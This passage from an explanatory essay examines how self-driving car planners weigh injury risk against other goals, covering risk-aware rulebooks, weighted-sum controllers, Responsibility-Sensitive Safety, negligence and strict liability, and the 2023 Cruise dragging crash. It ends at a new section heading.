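The original rulebooks judge a drive after it has happened, when everyone's movements are known. A planner has to choose beforehand. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* therefore gives each rule its own risk measure and threshold, and the planner compares the excess:

excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

The risk is whatever the rule's own measure gives, so one rule can use the average and another CVaR.

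In the paper's worked example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) on a two-lane road, and a group of pedestrians is on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The car can keep its speed, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s², or keep its speed and move over by 1 metre. There are four possible scenarios:

- Nobody enters the road (98 per cent).
- Someone enters whatever the car does, perhaps by tripping (0.1 per cent).
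- Someone enters if the car slows at all (0.9 per cent).
- Someone enters only if the car slows by more than 3 m/s² (1 per cent).

The last two scenarios exist because a pedestrian who wants to cross may think a slowing car is giving way, so the chance that someone steps out depends on what the car does.

| Trajectory | Chance someone steps out | Collision violation if they do | Leaving the lane | Holding up traffic | Discomfort |
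|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks first, keeping to the lane second, and traffic flow and comfort last, with no ranking between those two. The collision violation is the square of the impact speed, and the lane violation is measured in metres. The traffic flow violation is the gap between the speed limit and the car's lowest speed. Discomfort is the square of the deceleration beyond a comfortable level.

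Slowing gently looks like the careful choice, but its average collision violation is nearly eight times as high as that of keeping speed:

keep speed: 0.001 × 225 = 0.225
slow gently: 0.01 × 175 = 1.75

Over 25 metres, gentle braking only reduces the impact speed from 15 to 13.2 metres per second. It also makes someone ten times as likely to step out. Gentle braking would lower the average only if it raised that chance by less than 29 per cent.

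A planner that predicts pedestrians' movements without accounting for their reactions to the car would wrongly choose slowing gently over keeping speed, because it would use the 0.1 per cent chance for both trajectories and calculate 0.175 for slowing gently. The example assumes the tenfold increase, and someone hidden behind a parked van can't react to a slowing car. But the example shows that slowing down isn't always safer.

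Here too, the best trajectory depends on the risk measure and the thresholds. In this table the thresholds for traffic flow and comfort are zero.

| Risk measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Lane threshold | Best trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3 | 0 | Keep speed |
| Value at risk, 99.9 per cent | 0 | 0 | Keep speed |
| Worst case | 200 | 0 | Slow gently |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | Stop |
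| Worst case | 0 | 1 metre | Move over |

Each trajectory comes out best in at least one row, although the ranking of the rules is the same in every row. The paper suggests that a regulator could write the ranking and a system designer could then add the measures and thresholds. In this example, the designer's measures and thresholds alone would determine which trajectory the car takes.

Slowing gently is the best option only if the threshold treats a collision at 13.2 metres per second (30 mph) as acceptable, because in the worst case the car hits someone at that speed. This is a strange threshold, since 13 per cent of pedestrians hit at about that speed in the British crash records died. The paper also reports that slowing gently is best under CVaR at levels above about 99.87 per cent, but it doesn't mention that this result needs a similar threshold. With a threshold of zero, stopping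 or moving over would still be better.

A real crash in Romania prompted the example. A Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and it hit an oncoming car. The example has no oncoming traffic, which makes moving over look better than it did in Romania. A planner for real roads would need a collision rule that also covers other vehicles.

### Finding the best trajectory in time

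Four trajectories are easy to compare by hand, but a real planner has a continuous range of them and may have to simulate other drivers to find the risk of each. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm for this problem.

The algorithm applies the rules one at a time, in order of priority. It divides the range of possible trajectories into boxes and evaluates the risk at the centre of each box. It assumes a limit on how fast risk can change between similar trajectories, which lets it calculate bounds for the whole box. For example, if the risk at the centre is 3 and can change by at most 1 before the edge, every trajectory in the box has a risk between 2 and 4. The whole box passes if the threshold is 5, but if the threshold is zero, the algorithm can discard the box as soon as it finds a trajectory elsewhere with a risk below 2, such as 1.5.

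The algorithm keeps splitting the largest boxes until time runs out, then passes the remaining trajectories to the next rule down. With its choice, it returns a limit on how far the excess at each level could be from the best achievable.

Wongpiromsarn tested this in a simulated motorway merge. A car travelling at 15 metres per second has five seconds to move into a gap between two others. The rules, in order of priority, cover collisions, how hard the driver behind has to brake, a three-second gap to the cars in front and behind, and comfort. Some simulated drivers react promptly and others late, weakly or not at all. The planner tries each merge against the same 200 samples of driver behaviour and uses CVaR for every rule except comfort.

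| Rule | Excess at the start | Excess at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 0 |
| Braking by the car behind | 0.28 m/s² | 0 |
| Gap to other cars | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The starting trajectory was a smooth curve that did not account for the other cars. The algorithm removed the excess braking first, then used the remaining time to improve comfort. After the braking risk fell below its threshold, the algorithm found some trajectories with even less braking but did not rank them higher for it.

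Some simulated cars may have collided even where the collision row shows zero. The collision rule measures how far the two vehicles overlap, and it allows an average overlap of up to 1.5 centimetres in the worst 5 per cent of samples, which is ten of the 200. One collision with an overlap of 15 centimetres and nine near misses would just meet the threshold, whatever the speed of the impact. The three-second rule is similarly loose, because its two-second threshold accepts gaps of about one second in the worst tenth of samples.

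The algorithm took 50.3 milliseconds on average, which would allow about 20 plans a second, and it always found its final trajectory within 22 milliseconds. These times exclude evaluating the risks. Each run needed about 370 evaluations, and checking each against all 200 samples would take up to 74,000 simulated merges per plan. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces this simulation. The stated limits on the excess don't yet account for a network's errors or for errors from using only 200 samples.

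The merge test did not include another planner for comparison. The paper's only baselines are in an artificial test with a single rule and a known answer. In that test, the new algorithm guaranteed as tight a limit as the better of two standard search methods and ruled out bad regions faster than either. A simple grid search found about as good an answer but could not give a guarantee. The merge test therefore shows that the method can run, but not that it drives better than a weighted sum would.

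### Using weights to imitate a ranking

A planner can also follow a priority order by minimising violations of the top level of rules, holding them at that minimum, and then doing the same for each lower level in turn. With three levels of rules and a final measure of performance, this takes four optimisations in every planning cycle. Many engineers prefer to minimise a single weighted sum with a very large weight on the top level.

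Researchers at Torc Robotics, a self-driving-truck company owned by Daimler Truck, built such a controller as a research prototype, separate from the software in the company's trucks. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller, W-SQP, which sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The planner may break any of these rules, but each violation adds a penalty equal to the square of its size (the "slack") times the weight of the rule's tier. Only physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute.

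Hajieghrary and colleagues call this a priority bias, because a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. The collision rule uses the same safe distance for everything the car tracks, so it doesn't rank a pedestrian above a parked van.

They ran W-SQP in 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo's public driving data. They compared it with planners that react to nearby traffic, with planners that select from a set of proposals, and with a replay of the recorded human driver. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, its average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points below the human's. The average hides some worse results, mostly in the scenarios where W-SQP's path differed most from the human's:

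- Staying off surfaces where a car can't drive: 2.9 points lower
- Keeping to the speed limit: 2.3 points lower
- Staying on the drivable surface: 2.1 points lower

W-SQP took a median of 28 milliseconds to plan. It replans every 100 milliseconds, and its slowest plan took 104. So a weighted sum can run fast enough for a car, with rare overruns, but it gains that speed by not strictly following the ranking.

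In later work, many of the same researchers asked when a weighted sum gives exactly the same result as a strict ranking. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove that it does so only if the trajectory that the ranking selects also has the lowest weighted total of all. That may sound obvious, but it turns the choice of weights into a calculation. For a convex problem, which roughly means one where any blend of two allowed trajectories is also allowed, a computer can work out the full set of valid weights. (Passing a fallen branch on the left or right is not a convex problem, because the blend goes through the branch.)

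In the three-manoeuvre emergency, any price of injury above about $605,000 leads to the same choice as putting injury strictly first. The threshold can be far higher in other emergencies. If lowering the injury risk by 0.01 percentage points adds $9,000 of damage, the planner makes the same choice as strict priority only when it prices an injury above $90 million.

The shape of the penalty matters as well. Suppose each mph above the speed limit is worth 10 units of saved time. With a plain penalty of 11 units per mph, the car never speeds. With a squared penalty, the car goes over the limit by 5 mph divided by the weight:

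| Weight | Speed above the limit, squared penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 mph |
| 10 | 0.5 mph |
| 1,000 | 0.005 mph |

Raising the weight shrinks the excess but never eliminates it, because the penalty for a tiny violation is close to zero. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that some excess remains at every finite weight whenever the planner has something to gain by breaking the rule. The result applies to W-SQP, which uses squared penalties because they made its solver more reliable. An excess of 0.005 mph is negligible, so in practice the weight only needs to be large enough to keep the excess small for the gains a car will actually encounter.

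With plain penalties, weights that preserve the strict ranking exactly can exist, but spacing the tiers far apart doesn't reliably find them. The researchers usually used weights of 1,000 for safety, 100 for legal rules and 10 for comfort. When they calculated valid weights for 11 types of driving scenario, the weights in nine of them were nearly equal or about 2 to 1 to 1. In three of those nine, the calculated weights were the midpoint of the range they searched, so those results show only that equal weights work there. In two scenario types from a separate check, the comfort weight had to be at least 89. The usual weight of 10 was too small to stop the planner from giving up comfort for performance, which ranked lower.

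Valid weights also go out of date quickly. No single set worked throughout any of the 14 driving episodes sampled. In one episode examined every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 sets were still valid a tenth of a second later, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The valid weights change when different limits start to restrict the car's choices, for example when another car pulls in ahead. An automatic monitor detected 55 per cent of the lapses.

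A strict ranking seems to have some practical value. The planner that solved the full sequence had fewer high-priority violations than one with flat weights in 12 of 16 simulated scenario types, just enough to be statistically significant. But a hybrid that used calculated weights, and ran the full sequence only when the monitor raised an alarm, did better than the full sequence in 9 of 11 types and worse in one. The researchers treat this second result as exploratory. The hybrid may have done better because following the ranking exactly at each moment doesn't guarantee the fewest violations over a whole drive.

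### Tiny gains and sharp limits

Without thresholds, a strict priority for injury makes every other cost almost irrelevant. Suppose one trajectory has an injury risk of 0.1000 per cent and does $300 of damage, and another has a risk of 0.0999 per cent and does $9,000. The planner chooses the second. This adds $8,700 of damage to reduce the chance of injury by one in a million, which works out to $8.7 billion per serious injury avoided. Almost any other road-safety measure would prevent more injuries for the same money.

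The risk estimates aren't precise enough to support such choices. Differences in the fourth digit are noise, because the two curves fitted to the British crash records differed by far more than that. Under strict priority, these differences would still decide nearly every case, since two calculated risks are almost never exactly equal, and the lower-ranked concerns would rarely count. Strict priority would also discourage driving at all, because a parked car usually injures fewer people than one on the road.

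Defenders of rulebooks address the problem of tiny gains by setting a risk threshold. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, treating all risks below the threshold as equally acceptable prevents "over-optimization of higher-priority rules" and gives lower-priority rules real influence. This does solve the problem, but it has a drawback.

When the threshold is 0.5 per cent and damage ranks second, the car crosses the centre line instead of hitting the parked car. This saves a combined $700 in damage and legal cost but raises the injury risk from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. With a weighted sum, the car would cross the line only if a serious injury were priced below about $233,000. NHTSA's figure for a MAIS3 injury is higher than that, even when lost quality of life is excluded. A planner that ranks injury first can therefore give less weight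 to avoiding injury than an ordinary cost calculation does.

The planner can even fail to favour a safer trajectory that stays within the accepted limit on every rule. In the pedestrian example, suppose those limits are an average collision violation of 0.3 and a lane deviation of 1 metre. Keeping speed and moving over then tie, because neither exceeds a limit. Moving over would remove the chance of hitting someone, but the planner does not favour it. This follows from the paper's proof that every trajectory without an excess is optimal.

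Just above the threshold, by contrast, the planner accepts large property damage for a tiny reduction in injury risk. If one trajectory has an injury risk of 0.51 per cent and another has a risk of 0.50 per cent with $50,000 more damage, the planner chooses the second. It accepts $500 million in damage per injury avoided, but would accept no extra damage to reduce the risk from 0.50 per cent to zero. The threshold also makes the planner sensitive to small errors. If new sensor readings move the estimated injury risk of crossing the centre line from 0.49 to 0.51 per cent, the car switches from crossing the line to hitting the parked car. At $1 million per injury, the same change would move a weighted sum by only $200.

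Defenders can also fairly reply that a cap is supposed to set a sharp limit, whereas a weighted sum allows any risk in exchange for enough of something else. If a regulator forbids an injury risk above 0.5 per cent, a car that accepts 0.51 per cent to save money has broken the rule, however small the difference. This is a good argument for having a cap, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk below it.

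Engineers can keep the cap and still count the risk below it by including injury twice in the ranking. The car first minimises any injury risk above 0.5 per cent, then minimises a weighted sum that includes the full injury risk. At $1 million per injury, this method selects the parked car. The Munich planner does something similar with its maximum acceptable risk. Engineers could also add more thresholds, such as a second injury limit of 0.2 per cent that ranks above damage. That also selects the parked car, but it only divides one sharp limit into two smaller ones.

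Someone still has to choose the ranking, and researchers disagree even about ordinary rules. In the simulated merge, keeping a gap to other cars ranks above comfort, while in W-SQP it is in the lowest tier, below comfort. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* cites survey data in which people also disagreed about the best way to drive, and gives this as a reason to state the ranking openly. An open ranking is easier to dispute than a hidden one, but disputing it also requires knowing the thresholds and risk measures.

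## When does avoiding blame increase the risk of injury?

A company has reason to rank legal cost highly because it pays that cost, while other people suffer most of the injuries. "Avoiding blame" can mean obeying traffic law, never being at fault in a collision, or keeping expected legal cost as low as possible. These aims usually, but not always, favour the same manoeuvre.

Suppose a mattress falls off a pickup truck in front of a self-driving car. The lane to the right is a bus lane that the car isn't allowed to use, and a motorcyclist may be coming up it fast from behind. Under the fault rule, whoever hits something ahead is to blame, which is similar to the at-fault rules in academic benchmarks. The figures are invented, and legal cost again excludes compensation.

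| Manoeuvre | Traffic violation | Chance of at-fault collision | Expected legal cost | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | None | 10% | $1,500 | 0.2% |
| Enter the bus lane | Serious | 0% | $2,500 | 0.5% |
| Straddle the line | Minor | 3% | $900 | 0.3% |

A car that obeys the law will brake, a car that avoids fault will enter the bus lane, and a car that minimises legal cost will straddle the line. Entering the bus lane has the highest legal cost because, in this example, a regulator is already investigating the company's lane violations. It is also the most dangerous choice. The fault rule does not count this danger because the motorcyclist would be the one who ran into something ahead.

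### A formula for fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to define fault precisely enough for software to avoid it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a mathematical proof of safety because test driving takes too long. They believed society would expect no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to restart after any change to the planning software. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, less than 1 per cent of that distance.

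No car can avoid every collision, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is therefore designed to ensure that the car never causes one. It formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

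For the first rule, the car behind must keep at least this distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time and must then brake at b_min or harder. The hardest braking it has to expect from the front car is b_max. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.)

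Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². These values are only for illustration.

d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the rear car can reliably brake at 6 m/s², the distance falls to 15 metres. If ice limits the rear car to 2 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the distance rises to 58 metres. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would be safest, but it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

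When the gap falls below the safe distance, both cars must make a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. Similar rules cover sideways movement, and a situation counts as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

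The paper proves that no collisions happen if everyone responds properly. So if two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them failed to respond properly and is responsible under RSS. Hidden road users complicate this, because a driver can crash into something that was hidden by a third vehicle without either party being clearly responsible.

### What a blameless car may still do

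In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian stands at a crossing facing a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed. If she steps out while the car is still a safe distance away, it must brake, because right of way "is given, not taken". If she steps out later and the car hits her, the car is not responsible.

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds leaves 12.5 metres for braking.

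| What the car does | Speed when it reaches her |
|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 34 mph |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 25 mph |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 11 mph |
| Brakes at 9 m/s² | Stops just in time |
| Approaches at 31 mph, brakes at 8 m/s² | Stops |

RSS requires evasive action when another road user fails to respond properly, but only if a "legal" evasive manoeuvre exists. Such a manoeuvre must avoid the collision completely, assuming the other road user carries on as before. It must also meet the car's duties to everyone else and stay within limits on braking and sideways acceleration. With b_max at 8 m/s² and no room to steer, this car has no legal manoeuvre available. Read literally, the definitions would leave it blameless in the first three rows, including the one in which it doesn't brake.

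Braking at 9 m/s² would save her, but it exceeds the limit. The limit exists because drivers behind rely on it when they choose their distance. But it applies even when no one is behind, and whether the person ahead would be bruised or killed. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had a similar gap, because it did not brake hard when braking could make the impact less severe but not prevent it.

RSS sets a minimum standard. A planner that meets it can still slow down near crossings and brake as hard as the limit allows, so the car doesn't have to hit her at 34 mph. But a company or regulator may treat the minimum as enough, and the standard provides no incentive to make the car approach at 31 mph instead of 34.

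Small details in the definitions can also shift blame from one party to the other. In another of the paper's examples, a pedestrian is running at 10 km/h on a residential road, and cars should not cross the runner's path less than about 15 metres ahead. If a car crosses farther ahead than that and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible. However, the paper's own values give a distance of about 5 metres, so the 15 looks like a mistake. Under the smaller figure, a car could cross about 5 metres ahead of the runner without being blamed.

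The rule for hidden people is equally sensitive to its assumptions. A car may assume that anyone it can't see is moving no faster than a reasonable limit, which can depend on the place. In the paper's example, a car may assume that a child behind a parked car won't run out. In Santa Monica, the girl crossed from behind a large SUV near a school. Whether RSS would blame a car for driving 17 mph there depends on the maximum pedestrian speed assumed for that street.

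### Mobileye's reply

Critics quickly asked whether RSS was about safety or liability. According to EE Times, an early version of the paper presented a policy that "won't lead to accidents of the AV's blame". Phil Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed RSS as a rigorous first attempt but doubted some of its assumptions. Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, pointed out that test engineers mean something different by "safe" than what computer scientists can prove.

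In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) replied that it was a misunderstanding to see RSS as a way to make manufacturers immune to liability. He wrote that human judgement includes avoiding both accidents and blame, and that RSS covers both. Under RSS, a car with a green light may not drive into one that is blocking the junction. A car may break traffic law to escape a collision, for example by crossing a solid line, as long as it doesn't cause another. But Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) also quotes him as saying that suppliers and manufacturers will be liable for accidents, so the industry needs a model that clarifies blame.

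The reply answers the criticism that RSS ignores avoidable collisions, but not that it ignores their severity. Shashua confirms that RSS doesn't let a car avoid one collision by causing a milder one. He argues that judgements of severity are subjective and may miss something crucial, such as a baby in the back of the car that seems better to hit.

This is a good argument against steering into occupied vehicles, but a weak one against hitting objects that are probably empty. In the three-manoeuvre emergency, RSS would forbid steering into the parked car, even though braking would be safer only if the estimated injury risk were wrong by more than a factor of 20. Shashua says society could add an exception, "blame transitivity", which would make whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it, but Mobileye chose not to include it.

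He also challenged critics to find an accident where RSS assigns blame contrary to common sense. Mobileye had found none among 37 types of crash that cover 99.4 per cent of some 6 million US crashes. The company did this check itself, and the check tested only how RSS assigns blame, so a model could pass it and still let a car hit people harder than necessary.

### Later work on RSS

Researchers have since found RSS's proofs easier to defend than the values used in them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved that a formal model of RSS avoids collisions however a car implements the rules, and added software monitors that detect when the proof's assumptions no longer hold. But in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman and colleagues found that road and vehicle conditions vary so much that it is hard to guarantee safety without driving too cautiously. *VLM-CASE* (2026)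 reports a similar problem in studies that fitted the values to human driving, since values that match the average driver may be too lax in bad weather and too cautious in good weather.

The two RSS rules most relevant to avoidable injury, those on limited visibility and avoidable accidents, have been the hardest to define precisely. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) translated RSS into a formal logic of obligations but left out both rules as too vague. Mobileye's own paper defines both, with the gaps described above.

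*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) treats compliance with its model as strong evidence that a car acted responsibly, and describes assigning liability as one of the model's first uses. Responsibility plays a smaller role in Geisslinger and colleagues' Munich planner, which gives less weight to the risk to people who created the danger but doesn't ignore it. The planner therefore still favors reducing an impact that isn't the car's fault.

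### Designing for the courtroom

In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017), then a law student at Stanford, argues that companies will build something like a liability shield, although Mobileye denies that RSS is one. Casey draws on the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, caring nothing for ethics but wanting to avoid paying damages or going to prison. On this view, a company that maximises profit will design its cars to reduce the harm it expects to pay for, and has no financial reason to reduce any other harm.

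In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. A self-driving car must either hit them or swerve so sharply that it overturns and injures its passenger. Suppose each injury costs $1 million. If the company must pay for all harm its cars cause, hitting the teenagers costs it $5 million and swerving costs $1 million, so the car swerves. If the law instead bars claims by people whose own carelessness contributed to the accident, hitting the teenagers costs the company nothing, so the car hits them.

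Most US states now divide damages according to blame. If the teenagers were 60 per cent to blame, the company would pay 40 per cent of $5 million, or $2 million, and the car would still swerve, as it would until their share reached 80 per cent. But in many states, anyone more than half to blame gets nothing. There, the company's bill for hitting the teenagers falls from $2.5 million to zero as their share passes 50 per cent, so a small change in the estimate of their blame around that point determines whether the car swerves or hits them.

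Casey expects the same logic to apply in ordinary driving. On some roads, Tesla's Autopilot tied the car's speed to the legal limit. A different speed would have changed the risk to passengers and everyone else, yet few people expected Tesla to work out the morally right speed for each road. Casey proposes that citizens change the law until the bad man's cheapest choice is also the right one.

The argument is a prediction from economic theory, and Casey presents no evidence of a planner that works this way. He acknowledges that insurance, bad publicity and uncertain regulation complicate the prediction, but considers their effects minor. For a company that needs a permit to operate, however, these factors may be the largest costs.

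Casey has also worked with the engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton on a contrasting proposal to base a car's behaviour on the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Engineers would ask how much care is owed to the people around the car, instead of what the company would pay if the car hit them. A driver owes some care even to people who break the rules, so the teenagers' carelessness could not reduce the value of their safety to zero.

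Mobileye's paper describes RSS as one interpretation of the same duty. Both the law and RSS depend on what "reasonable" means, which is hard to define. Courts define it case by case, but a car's planning software has to be given a definition before any crash happens.

### Negligence and strict liability

One answer comes from a 1947 ruling by another American judge, Learned Hand. Under the Hand formula, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent:

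B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens. A company pays for harm under a negligence rule only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

In an invented example, a company chooses how fast its cars pass a school. The costs are for 1,000 trips, and delay costs the company money through lower fares.

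| Speed | Cost of delay | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost, strict liability | Company's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | $0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 15 mph | $250 | $200 | $450 | $450 | $250 |
| 8 mph | $600 | $100 | $700 | $700 | $600 |

Slowing from 25 to 15 mph costs $250 and prevents $300 of harm, so a company that doesn't slow to 15 is negligent. Slowing further to 8 mph costs another $350 and prevents only $100 of harm, so reasonable care doesn't require it. Both liability rules make 15 mph the company's cheapest choice, which is also the cheapest for society.

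Only strict liability makes the company's cost match the social cost at every speed. Under negligence, a company that drives at 15 mph pays $250 of the $450 social cost, and the people it injures bear the other $200. If the 1,000 trips earn $300 before these costs, the company loses $150 under strict liability but makes $50 under negligence. A negligence rule can therefore encourage a careful company to run trips that do more harm than good.

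These results assume that injured people recover their full losses. Suppose only 40 per cent of the harm leads to a payment. Driving at 25 mph then costs the company $200 under either rule, while driving at 15 mph costs $330 under strict liability and $250 under negligence, so the company will drive too fast. Punitive damages can correct this if courts set the total payment at 2.5 times the harm in the cases that succeed. Under negligence, a court must also work out the right speed. Strict liability avoids this, but it may give pedestrians less reason to be careful unless their own carelessness reduces what they receive.

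Even a liability rule that works perfectly creates its incentive through the total amount the company pays, including compensation. A planner that counts legal cost but not compensation would therefore leave out most of that incentive.

### Software that applies the Hand formula

*Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess et al., 2025) proposes using the formula to judge whether a self-driving car's decision was acceptable. Developers now often define foreseeable events by the range of values seen in simulations, which can leave out rare but serious events. If a car has no data about children chasing balls, its developers could then class an accident involving such a child as unforeseeable, though any driver would expect it in a quiet neighbourhood.

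The method starts with a library of scenarios in which experts agree how a reasonable self-driving car would behave. The burden is the difference between what the real car expected its drive to cost and what the reasonable car's behaviour would have cost. The software then calculates the expected loss by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a loss taken from insurance data, court awards or crash statistics. If the burden is lower than the expected loss, the accident was foreseeable and the company could be liable.

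The paper's example has a child running after a ball in two settings.

| | Quiet neighbourhood | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of stopping | $28,000 | $1,878,000 |
| Expected loss | $1,162,965 | $868,190 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

On the highway, a sudden stop could kill the car's passenger in a rear-end collision, so driving on is acceptable under the method. But the burden seems to be calculated as if the passenger's death were nearly certain, while the expected loss is based on only a 45 per cent chance that the child dies. If a stop had less than about a 47 per cent chance of leading to the costs in the example, driving on would be unacceptable. A planner that applies probabilities to only one side of the formula will favour the person whose harm is on the other side, here the passenger.

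The result also depends on which moment before impact the method analyses. Kraus and colleagues chose three seconds before in the neighbourhood and two seconds before on the highway, when each car could still have avoided the crash. They list this choice as an open problem, along with finding data and deciding what a reasonable self-driving car would do. The method is a research proposal that nobody has yet tested against court decisions. It also uses the formula in an unusual way. Courts mainly use it to decide whether someone was careless, which is a separate question from whether a death was foreseeable, since even an entirely foreseeable death can be too costly to prevent.

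### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet under the car, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The other driver left the scene.

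Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software's usual response to a side impact was to pull over, and it did not recognise that a person was underneath the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

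Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a car stopped in a lane blocks traffic and may be hit from behind. It is dangerous when somebody may be under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay in place after more types of collision.

Applying a fault rule to the first impact would have put the blame on the human driver and left out the pullover, which caused the part of the injury that Cruise's car could most clearly have avoided. Any measure that only assigns each crash to one party has this weakness, because a car can greatly worsen a crash that someone else caused.

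The wish to avoid blame also affected what Cruise told the public and regulators. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders were fixated on correcting reports that their car, and not the other driver, had caused the accident. At a meeting with regulators the next day, staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. The investigators blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive the regulators.

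California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports
- $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report

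All three penalties were for what Cruise reported or failed to report, not for the dragging itself. They total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the loss of the permits. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it in a competitive market.

This complicates Casey's prediction. A planner that estimated legal cost from fines and typical court awards would have left out by far the most expensive consequence, which depended on whether regulators still trusted the company. A company minimising its expected losses would have disclosed everything on the first day.

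### New liability rules and a large verdict

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not negligent. The injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so this is not full strict liability.

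The new directive makes that easier to show. It explicitly counts software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If a company's chance of losing a justified claim rises from 20 to 60 per cent as a result, its expected compensation triples, with no change to its cars. (These percentages are invented.)

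The directive also limits how much a manufacturer can benefit from someone else's fault. A court may reduce the payment if the injured person was partly to blame, but not because a third party contributed. If a driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and a defect then caused a car placed on the EU market to drag her, the driver's fault would not reduce what the manufacturer owed her for the harm from the dragging. The manufacturer could still try to recover money from the driver.

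US juries have reached different verdicts in lawsuits over crashes blamed on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In October 2023, a California jury cleared Tesla over a fatal crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and his car killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame, making its share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

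The Autopilot case is only a rough guide to what a robotaxi company would face, since Autopilot requires an attentive driver. A robotaxi company may face more liability because it has no driver to take the other two thirds of the blame. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 million award has an expected cost of $200,000, more than the $138,025 that NHTSA lists as the average legal cost of a death.

Awards of this size give companies a stronger reason to prevent deaths that a jury might blame on them, but little extra reason to protect the motorcyclist in the bus lane, whose injury would still count as his own fault.

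## What do laws and standards allow to be traded?

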